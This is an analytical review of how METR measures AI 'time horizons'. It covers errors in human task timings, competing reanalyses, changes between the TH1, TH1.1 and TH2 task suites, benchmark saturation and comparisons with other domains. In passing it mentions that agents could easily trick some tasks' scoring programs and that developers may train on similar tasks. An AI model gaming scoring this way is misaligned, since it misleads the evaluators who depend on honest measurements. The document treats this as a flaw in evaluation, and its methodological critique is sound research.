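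Random errors of this size in task lengths bias the estimated horizons. A task can rank among the longest in the suite because it really is long, or because someone worked slowly or guessed too high. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore more likely to be overestimated, which lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. Errors also flatten the fitted curve, which shortens the 80% horizons.

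Barry estimated the effect with a method called SIMEX, which adds further random errors to the human times, measures how much the horizons change and extrapolates back to what they would be with no errors. This lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. It also brought the estimates from several different curves closer together. They ranged from about 8 to 12 hours before the correction, and from about 6 hours 50 minutes to 7 hours 50 minutes after it.

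The size of the correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The errors made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5.

METR leaves out failed human attempts, which causes an error in the opposite direction. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours. Thomas Kwa of METR defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but acknowledges that counting failures would increase the estimated task times. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. That is similar in size to Barry's correction for Opus 4.6, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

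ErnestScribbler also accounted for the uncertainty in how long each task takes humans throughout the calculation. This widened the confidence intervals for horizons by only 14%, because independent errors on many tasks partly offset each other. But an error that affects every task in the same way doesn't average out. If METR's timed workers were all too slow or all too fast, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

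Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's methods would produce such a shared error. METR recruited the 140 workers it timed mainly through its staff's professional network, and each did about four tasks. A typical task in TH1 had around three successful timings. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. Only the fastest person on each task received a speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most people had a financial reason to work slowly.

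Kwa and colleagues themselves reported evidence that unfamiliarity slowed people down. They reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Such delays have little to do with how hard the work is, and they may partly explain why difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. On a set of real tasks from METR's code, the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors.

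Witkin concludes that METR's human times and horizons are inflated. The comparison with maintainers supports this if the aim is to estimate when AI could replace experienced employees. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* makes the same point and adds that using tasks that need little background knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because most software work needs a lot of it. But if the horizon describes a skilled newcomer, as METR intends, it should include the effects of slow reading and unfamiliar code. The hourly pay and the narrow recruitment would still be problems. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 doesn't measure how large they are, because it comes from differences among the people METR did recruit.

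### Disagreement about 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is less robust than the 50% horizon, and reanalyses disagree about whether METR's figures for it are too high or too low. Barry's alternative curves and error corrections mostly raise the figures, while Moss argued that they were about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of less than one minute, compared with METR's estimate of around 15 minutes.

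Moss's model distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task of that length. An unusually hard task lowers the chance of success more than an unusually easy one raises it, so the length at which a system succeeds on 80% of random tasks is shorter than the length at which it has an 80% chance on an average task. Moss believed that METR had calculated the horizon for average tasks. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects the hard tasks because it is fitted to all the runs, and Moss withdrew that part of the argument.

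A statistician who works with METR then reported a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The gap probably arose because Moss treated experts' estimates and actual timings alike, so errors in the estimates appeared as differences in difficulty. A system's apparent reliability on short tasks therefore depends partly on how accurately experts estimated the length of long tasks.

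### Public tasks and public topics

If an AI developer trained a system on METR's tasks, deliberately or by accident, the system's measured horizon would overstate its ability. In TH1.1, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, all five RE-Bench tasks and one SWAA task are public, which is about 15% of the suite. Witkin found a much greater risk in TH1. Of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in that suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks.

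Barry checked for an effect by recalculating every system's horizon from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%.

Almost all of that fall came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs on them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimizing programs, and Opus 4.6 is generally unusually good at this. Barry therefore regards its results as genuine, and as an example of how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

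Developers can train on similar tasks even when a benchmark's own tasks are private. shash42 points out that the HCAST paper describes what every task is about, including the private ones. Many of the tasks that take a person between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are machine-learning problems or cybersecurity puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer could buy or generate thousands of similar exercises. TH1 has only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

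shash42 doesn't accuse developers of doing this to look good on METR's chart. They have commercial reasons to improve at programming and machine learning anyway, and OpenAI has openly said that it targets such skills in its Codex models. The concern is that METR measures the very skills on which developers concentrate, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

Kwa accepts much of this. Developers train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and any automatically scored test task could be used for this training. To avoid overestimating real ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do. Barry's comparison of public and private tasks can't detect the problem, because training on a topic would improve performance on both.

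There is less support for another of shash42's objections, that the relationship between human time and AI success nearly disappears without the very short SWAA tasks. A commenter removed those tasks from METR's data and found almost the same slope, although human time then explained about 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%. Barry likewise found that removing them changes recent horizons by less than 10%.

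### Which growth curve fits

Moss asked whether the data favour steady doubling over other patterns by fitting four growth curves to the TH1.1 results. All four fit about equally well, with nearly identical accuracy on results left out of the fit, but their forecasts differ by years:

| Growth in ability | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | Average forecast for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
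| Constant | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Kwa suggested that results going back to GPT-2 would rule out some of these curves. When Moss added the older systems, all four curves still fit about equally well. No task in TH1.1 takes more than 30 hours, so the forecasts also assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty stays the same on tasks thousands of times longer.

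Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that progress might already be slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems up to November 2025 and found that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025. Their curve differed from METR's horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

Ge and colleagues measured those errors in minutes rather than as ratios, which gives the newest systems nearly all the influence, since a tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon amounts to less than a minute. They caution that the two curves are not directly comparable, because METR fitted its own to the logarithms of the horizons.

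Later results contradict that S-curve. Such a curve is steepest at its turning point, where it reaches half its maximum. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed turning point, had a horizon of 137 minutes, which implies a maximum of no more than about four and a half hours. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is above five hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, with one S-curve for the underlying language models and another for their ability to reason step by step. It put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026. Under this model, growth can look exponential for years as one technology takes over from another, then stop if no new one arrives. Fitting a straight line to past horizons can't rule that out. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as evidence that forecasts are fragile rather than as forecasts.

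Changing the definition of a horizon can alter the trend much more than changing the curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so this standard drops with task length. Horizons under this definition doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

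A follow-up, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, reported a horizon of more than 800,000 years. The horizon is the point where the curves for people and the AI system cross. If the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a small change in either one moves that point a long way. The follow-up acknowledges that the estimate is very sensitive to the human data.

### What survives refitting

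Every reanalysis that keeps METR's definition finds a rapid rise in horizons, but some assign the newest systems a different number of hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Moss obtained nearly the same doubling time, 4.3 months, with a different statistical model. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, even when the horizons themselves changed by much more.

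Witkin objects that errors in the human times may not affect all tasks equally. Specialists might do a two-second task no faster than METR's timed workers but finish long tasks much faster. METR would then overstate the length of long tasks, which would make its doubling times too short.

The effect depends on how much of the trend is considered. If specialists needed only a tenth of the recorded time for 50-minute tasks but the full time for two-second ones, the rise from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would shrink from 10.5 doublings to about 7, and the doubling time would lengthen from roughly 7 months to 10. Growth would still be exponential and fast. Kwa similarly argues that METR's tasks span such a wide range of lengths that even length-related errors would not change the long-run trend much.

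Over a single year, a smaller distortion could skew the trend just as much. In the earlier example, horizons appear to grow from one hour to eight in a year. If specialists are 5 times faster on one-hour tasks and 10 times faster on eight-hour tasks, the real growth is from 12 minutes to 48, and the doubling time is six months instead of four. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data.

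When METR released TH1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and a reanalysis can't supply timings for the other 26.

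## What happens when a suite is extended, saturates or is replaced

METR has changed its suite twice, first with TH1.1 and then with TH2. Each time it changed the tasks but kept the same formula, whereas reanalyses change the statistics and keep the tasks fixed. Testing a system on both the old and new suites is therefore a small experiment on how much its horizon depends on the tasks.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

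To make TH1.1, METR removed 15 of TH1's 170 tasks, added 73 from HCAST and revised 53 of the tasks it kept. It changed only the definition in 27 of the revised tasks, only the human time in 13, and both in the other 13. Fewer than half of TH1.1's tasks are therefore unchanged from TH1. METR usually removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring program had errors, or agents could easily trick the scoring. It removed or redefined 55 tasks for such reasons, about a third of the original suite.

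METR more than doubled its tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, but the number of these that people had completed under timed conditions fell from six to five.

METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 systems it had measured on TH1. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and some had been far from the best of their day. METR's announcement compares the two estimates for seven systems:

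| System | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

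Six of the seven new estimates fall within the old 95% intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate is below the old lower bound of 4.0 minutes. The overall agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1. As METR points out, the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, so estimates from two overlapping sets should agree more closely than that.

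METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own program, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, METR ran five systems on the TH1 tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, while the other three changed by less than 20%. On the new suite, three systems had almost the same horizon with either program. METR concludes that the new tasks and chance variation between runs account for most of the changes in the table. Even so, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third on identical tasks, so a change of 10% or 20% in a single system's horizon means little.

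### How new tasks change the slope

From TH1 to TH1.1, the horizon estimates fell for the older systems and rose for the newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On TH1, the horizon grew from 8.5 minutes to 138 minutes between the two models, which is four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.6 minutes to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

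Each system's horizon depends mostly on tasks near its own level, so changing a suite can affect one system's horizon more than another's. New ten-minute tasks that are unusually hard for AI would lower GPT-4's horizon but hardly change GPT-5's. Revising how long a task takes humans can also have an uneven effect. If METR doubled the recorded length of a four-hour task that GPT-5 solves, only the stronger systems' horizons would rise.

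The change in doubling time depends on where the trend starts:

| Start of trend | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold growth a year) | 197 days (3.6-fold), using TH1 results for the three oldest systems |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treated the update as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024, a claim that had been speculative when it rested on only six data points. But TH1 already showed tenfold annual growth from 2024 on, once it included 2025 systems. TH1.1 adds limited support because it tests many of the same systems on many of the same tasks. The starting year also affects the growth rate more than the suite does. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 raises annual growth on TH1.1 from about 7-fold to 17-fold.

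The new suite made at least one recent gain look smaller. Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months after GPT-5, and its horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on TH1 but only 1.5 times as long on TH1.1. Someone could have used this comparison to argue that progress slowed in late 2025, though others read the same update as evidence of an acceleration.

### Saturation at the top of the chart

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores get closer together. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no system can score much above 93% without cheating. The best systems since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between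 them could be noise.

Saturation makes the time horizon estimates on METR's chart less certain. A system's successes set a lower bound on its horizon, but only its failures can set an upper bound. If a system succeeded on every task, METR's formula would fit the results better the longer the assumed horizon, so no finite horizon would fit best.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to saturating the suite in February 2026. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time. That leaves those ten and the five it never solved to limit the upper end of the estimate of its ability.

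METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12 hours. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The interval is lopsided because some of the bootstrap's simulated suites leave out most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. In those suites, the fitted curve reaches 50% far beyond the longest real task, which takes about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, which was 14.5 hours before METR's correction in March, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

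The long tasks added in TH1.1 narrowed the confidence interval only briefly. For Opus 4.5, they lowered its upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval widened again with Opus 4.6, less than a month after METR released the suite.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current suite. A point near the top of the chart was then good evidence that a system exceeded the suite's range, but poor evidence of how far it did so. METR also had no horizons at that time for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every notable release, so the trend in the best measured horizon can lag behind the best available system.

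### What longer tasks cost

Most tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, so METR concluded in its February 2026 report that it had to build much longer ones. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays at least $50 an hour.

The real cost would be higher, because one timing per task is not enough. If METR wanted three successful timings per task, the typical number in TH1, and people again failed about half the time, it would need about six attempts per task. If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, that would cost about $48,000 per task, or $960,000 for 20 tasks.

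Finding enough skilled people and staff time may be harder than finding the money. A 160-hour task is a month of full-time work, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs to do one. Fewer people also have the skills to finish tasks this long. METR's staff spent several researcher-years on the timings for HCAST and RE-Bench, and those timings are still incomplete.

Each long task also needs a precise description and a scoring program that agents can't trick. METR had to drop or redefine a third of TH1's tasks, and most of those were far shorter. A new suite can also become less useful before it is finished. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks in which an agent has to recreate existing software. AI systems seem to have partly saturated it during its development, and its tasks turned out to be less like those already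 in METR's suite.

The need for automatic scoring also affects which long tasks get into a suite. Most ten-minute programming jobs are easy to specify and check, but work that takes a month usually depends on other people and has goals that shift. The month-long jobs that a program can grade are unusual because they can be completely specified, such as porting a game or writing a compiler. Cotra notes that agents have done some jobs of this kind, which would take people weeks or months, better than their measured horizons would suggest. If most of a suite's longest tasks are like this, the newest systems will get longer horizons than they would on typical work of the same length, and the trend will look too steep.

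### TH2

Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's third suite on 20 November 2026. It has tasks that should take people far longer than any in TH1.1. METR also added open-ended tasks and has people judge the results.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information. The doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two recent trends on TH1.1, which are 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

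The result helps to settle a doubt about Opus 4.6. Its horizon was more than twice that of the previous best system, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, and Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The trend continued on a suite with much longer tasks, whereas later systems should have fallen below it if a nearly saturated suite had greatly exaggerated the horizon of Opus 4.6. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in about August, and GPT-6 Astra was at about that level by November.

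This argument depends on the human times for the new tasks, and Faisal reports that most of those are estimates. If they are as accurate as Alexander Barry found experts' estimates to be on TH1.1, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. An error shared by all the estimates would matter most, because it would not average out. If experts overestimate week-long tasks by a factor of two, GPT-6 Astra's real horizon is about 20 hours, and its gain over the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is 0.7 doublings instead of 1.7.

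Checking for a shared error requires timing people on at least some of the week-long tasks. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their title, which describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite removes the old ceiling on the tasks but relies more on judgement about how long those tasks are.

### Other benchmarks that wore out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks that major developers had used in their technical reports. Nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but benchmarks put together by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones. METR's TH1.1 fits the finding about private questions, since about 85% of its tasks are private and it still ran out of hard tasks within months. Even when systems can't memorize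 the answers, they can still get better at that kind of task.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repairs to Python projects, lost its value for additional reasons. OpenAI said in February 2026 that AI systems had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the software tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A system can therefore score too high by remembering repairs, or too low because the tests reject its valid ones.

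We can't assume the two errors cancel, because they affect systems differently. A newer system may have seen more of the benchmark in its training data, and may also have learned which of several valid repairs the tests accept. Its score could then rise even if it is no better at repairing unfamiliar software. The problem is worst when the best systems fail only a small share of the tasks. Tasks with faulty tests can then make up much of that share, and the last few points of progress may depend on passing tests that a correct solution should fail.

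Broken tasks can distort METR's chart in the same way. The strongest systems' time horizons depend on their failures on a few long tasks, so one long task that nobody could pass would lower all of their horizons, and a loophole in the scoring would raise them. Checking each long task is therefore more important than checking one question among thousands.

### Joining suites into one trend

No single suite covers the whole history of language models, so any long chart has to combine several. METR combined TH1 and TH1.1 by keeping the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and using TH1.1 horizons for all later models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

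Joining the results this way assumes that a minute of human time represents the same difficulty in both suites. As a rough check, a straight line fitted on logarithmic scales to the TH1 and TH1.1 horizons of the seven systems in the first table has a slope of about 1.26, so one doubling on TH1 corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on TH1.1. If the same ratio applied to the oldest systems, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 155 days instead of 196.

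Not extending the oldest results is reasonable because they depend mainly on the 66 very short tasks, which are in both suites. But it also means that the two trends agree at 196 days partly because they share the three points that anchor the early end of the line.

Another method comes from price statistics. When the basket of goods in a price index changes, statisticians often calculate the index with both the old and new baskets for one period, then rescale the old series to match the new one in that period. On METR's chart, a system measured on both suites could serve as the link. Linking at the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would multiply all the old horizons by 0.65, while linking at GPT-5 would multiply them by 1.55. GPT-3.5's adjusted horizon would be 2.4 times as long with the GPT-5 link as with the GPT-4 link. Relying on a single link is therefore risky, and using several helps only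 if they give similar scaling factors.

Benchmarks scored in percentages have no common unit such as human time. Lee gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU on which the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. There is no direct way to compare that rise with the last few points on MMLU. Item response theory can place both tests on one scale. In its simplest form,

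log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

where p is a system's expected score, θ is its ability and b is the difficulty of the test. If a system scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one, the log odds are 2.2 and −1.4, so the new test is 3.6 units harder. Later systems can then take only the new test and still get a place on the old scale. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks along these lines in its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each system.

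The calculation works only if the linking systems' scores are informative and not inflated. Near 100%, a small error in a score makes a large difference. If the old score were 95% instead of 90%, the gap between the tests would grow from 3.6 units to 4.3. Training on the old test similarly makes the linking system look more able than it is, and so makes the new test look harder than it is. Every later system that does well on the new test then gets too much credit. For SWE-bench Verified, earlier systems with less exposure to the test would therefore make better links than those that came just before its retirement.

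Developers also withdraw old systems over time, which leaves fewer to link an old suite to a new one. The TH1.1 trend includes two systems, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, only because METR ran the new tasks on them before their developer withdrew them.

Both methods assume that the suites measure the same ability. If the old suite tests factual knowledge and the new one tests the ability to complete long programming projects, a system can improve on one without improving on the other, and the height of the joined line depends on which systems were run on both.

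Even a good join between the old and new suites does not give the scale equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Human time is measured in real units, but Nguyen and Fithian found in their reanalysis that equal multiples of it were not equal steps in difficulty. They recommend checking how difficulty rises with human time whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks. On TH2 that check is least reliable for the week-long tasks, where it matters most, because the human time for most of them is only an expert's guess. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each factor of two in those guesses moves the newest points by up to 3.6 months of progress.

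## Comparisons with other kinds of tasks

METR's suites consist mostly of software tasks, so comparing them with each other can't show whether AI has progressed in the same way on other kinds of work. That requires evidence from other people's benchmarks and from work that METR's suites leave out.

### Horizons on other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new test runs. The benchmarks cover science questions, contest mathematics, programming, computer use, video and self-driving. For some, METR had results for each task or difficulty level and could fit a curve as usual. For others it had only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. In those cases, METR assumed the average steepness from its own suite,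 where each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8, and found the horizon that would produce the published score.

Multiple-choice tests need one more change, because a system can guess. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, the formula becomes

p = c + (1 − c) σ(β(log h − log t))

With four options, c is 0.25, and a system scores 62.5% on questions at its horizon instead of 50%.

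| Kind of task | 50% horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Not comparable (separate method) | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | None |

Computer use therefore lagged far behind in time horizon but not in growth rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or a little under two years at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's estimate of the lag. Self-driving was falling further behind, because its measure doubles once every 20 months, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time.

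The human times behind these figures are often rough. For the AIME, a 15-question, 180-minute mathematics exam, METR divided the time among the questions by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For another mathematics benchmark, Thomas Kwa estimated times by attempting sample questions himself. The results also depend on how steeply success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. On METR's own suite, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, it overstated how fast horizons grew, because success falls much more steeply there than METR had assumed.

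The main computer-use benchmark, OSWorld, had no task-by-task results to check the assumption against. Its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizons may partly reflect poor tools.

The method failed on video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores, METR found that accuracy would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that long videos simply contain more irrelevant footage, so it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

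This evidence is about video length, though, and not directly about human time, because viewers can skip ahead and METR had no timings of people answering the questions. METR's explanation is that a question about an hour of video may need no more steps than a question about a minute of it. Price was an equally poor predictor of success in a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

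METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most systems, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. This is sensible because a horizon means little when length hardly affects success, but it limits METR's finding of exponential growth "everywhere we look" to domains where it could calculate a horizon. The available benchmarks were already a selective sample, because people mostly build them where tasks are cheap to run and score. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

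### How far the levels can differ

In a 2025 essay, *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why AI with a one-hour horizon had not taken over most ten-minute jobs. Part of the answer was that the horizon would have been very different on other tasks. On OSWorld, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI system scored 42.5%. That score was low for tasks that typically took people under two minutes, given that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's suite at the time. Epoch AI expected rapid progress, with OSWorld scores passing 85% by the end of 2025.

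Chess gives the opposite result. A calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, which Epoch AI cites, suggests that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, and modern ones decades. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative. Even if it is accurate, nobody in 1993 would have concluded from it that computers could do a day's work of other kinds.

Epoch AI's other example of a long horizon is finding information in texts that would take a person days to read. METR would not count this as a long task, because many people could search different parts of the text at once. This definition excludes some of the most extreme cases, though not chess, where each move depends on the ones before. METR expects horizons on economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

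Epoch AI concluded that METR's doubling time deserved more attention than the one-hour figure. The nine benchmarks partly support that conclusion, since growth rates varied much less across them than the time horizons themselves. But comparing growth rates assumes that a doubling in one domain is equivalent to a doubling in another, which is a poor assumption when the time a task takes humans predicts AI success strongly in one domain and weakly in the other.

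### Ordinary work, judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test outside software of the link between how long a task takes and whether AI succeeds at it. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they wrote or collected 12,078 examples. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and people with experience of the job judged the answers, giving more than 60,000 evaluations in total. The evaluators also said how long the work takes, which was between one and ten hours for most tasks.

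The evaluators rated each response from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably view it. Mertens and colleagues counted a 7 or higher as success, meaning the work was usable without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time. They matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and exceeded one 27%.

Task length made surprisingly little difference. With human time T in minutes, the fitted curve is

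log(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T

Multiplying task length by ten lowers the log odds of success by 0.27. On METR's curve, with a β of 0.8, the same increase would lower them by about 1.84, nearly seven times as much. The table compares the curve from the workers' evaluations with a curve that has the same success rate at one hour but METR's steepness.

| Human time | Workers' evaluations | Same success at 1 hour, METR's steepness |
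|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 21% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 4% |

When the curve of success rate against task length is steep, progress comes in what Mertens and colleagues call crashing waves. AI goes from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. When the curve is flat, progress is a rising tide, with success rates on short and long tasks improving together. Mertens and colleagues found almost parallel curves for leading models from 2023–24 and from 2025, so newer models had improved by about the same amount at every length.

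A time horizon is nearly meaningless on a curve this flat. For a pool of models that includes small and old ones, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Raising the success rate by 2.5 percentage points would more than double the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only about 8%, far below the 28% that METR required in its study of other benchmarks. In roughly half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero, in which case no horizon exists.

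The flat curve also explains why Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.7 months, which makes progress look faster than it does on METR's suite. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70% in 15 months, a gain of 0.44 in log odds, or 0.029 a month. Doubling the task length lowers the log odds by only 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.08, so less than three months of progress is enough to offset it. If success fell as steeply with task length as it does on METR's suite, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 19 months. The failure rate, which they found halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, is easier to interpret here. If that continued, the best models would do 88% to 97% of these tasks to the minimum standard by 2030, a projection they regard as an upper bound.

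Some of the flatness may come from the study's design. Errors in the evaluators' time estimates would flatten the curve, as errors in METR's human times do. But errors could explain the whole sevenfold difference only if they made up about 85% of the variation in the reported times, which seems too high. The standard of success probably matters more, since one mistake can make a long program fail a software test, while a manager may accept a long report with a weak paragraph. Evaluators also judged written responses, although many of the tasks involve more than writing.

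But part of the difference is likely to be real. Writing ten similar letters takes longer than writing one but is no harder for a language model. METR's tasks are supposed to exclude work that splits so easily into pieces, while ordinary jobs include a lot of it. Even within software, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is an uneven guide to difficulty. Across occupations, Mertens and colleagues found that it is a weak guide. Success rates varied about as much with the kind of work (49.8% in legal jobs, 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair) as with a hundredfold or thousandfold change in task length.

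### Tasks that need judgement

Workers can usually tell whether a letter or a plan is acceptable, but judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing is harder and may take months. Kinniment and colleagues included hard-to-judge work like this in METR's November 2026 results, alongside the new software suite. In one task, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then graded. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments.

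Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the systems scored arguments less well than people did. The same article quotes METR as rating newer systems, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is more favourable than the finding that no evaluation was useful, but both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being one that METR would want to use. Reporting only that finding omits the year's improvement, which still left the systems only marginally above the bar.

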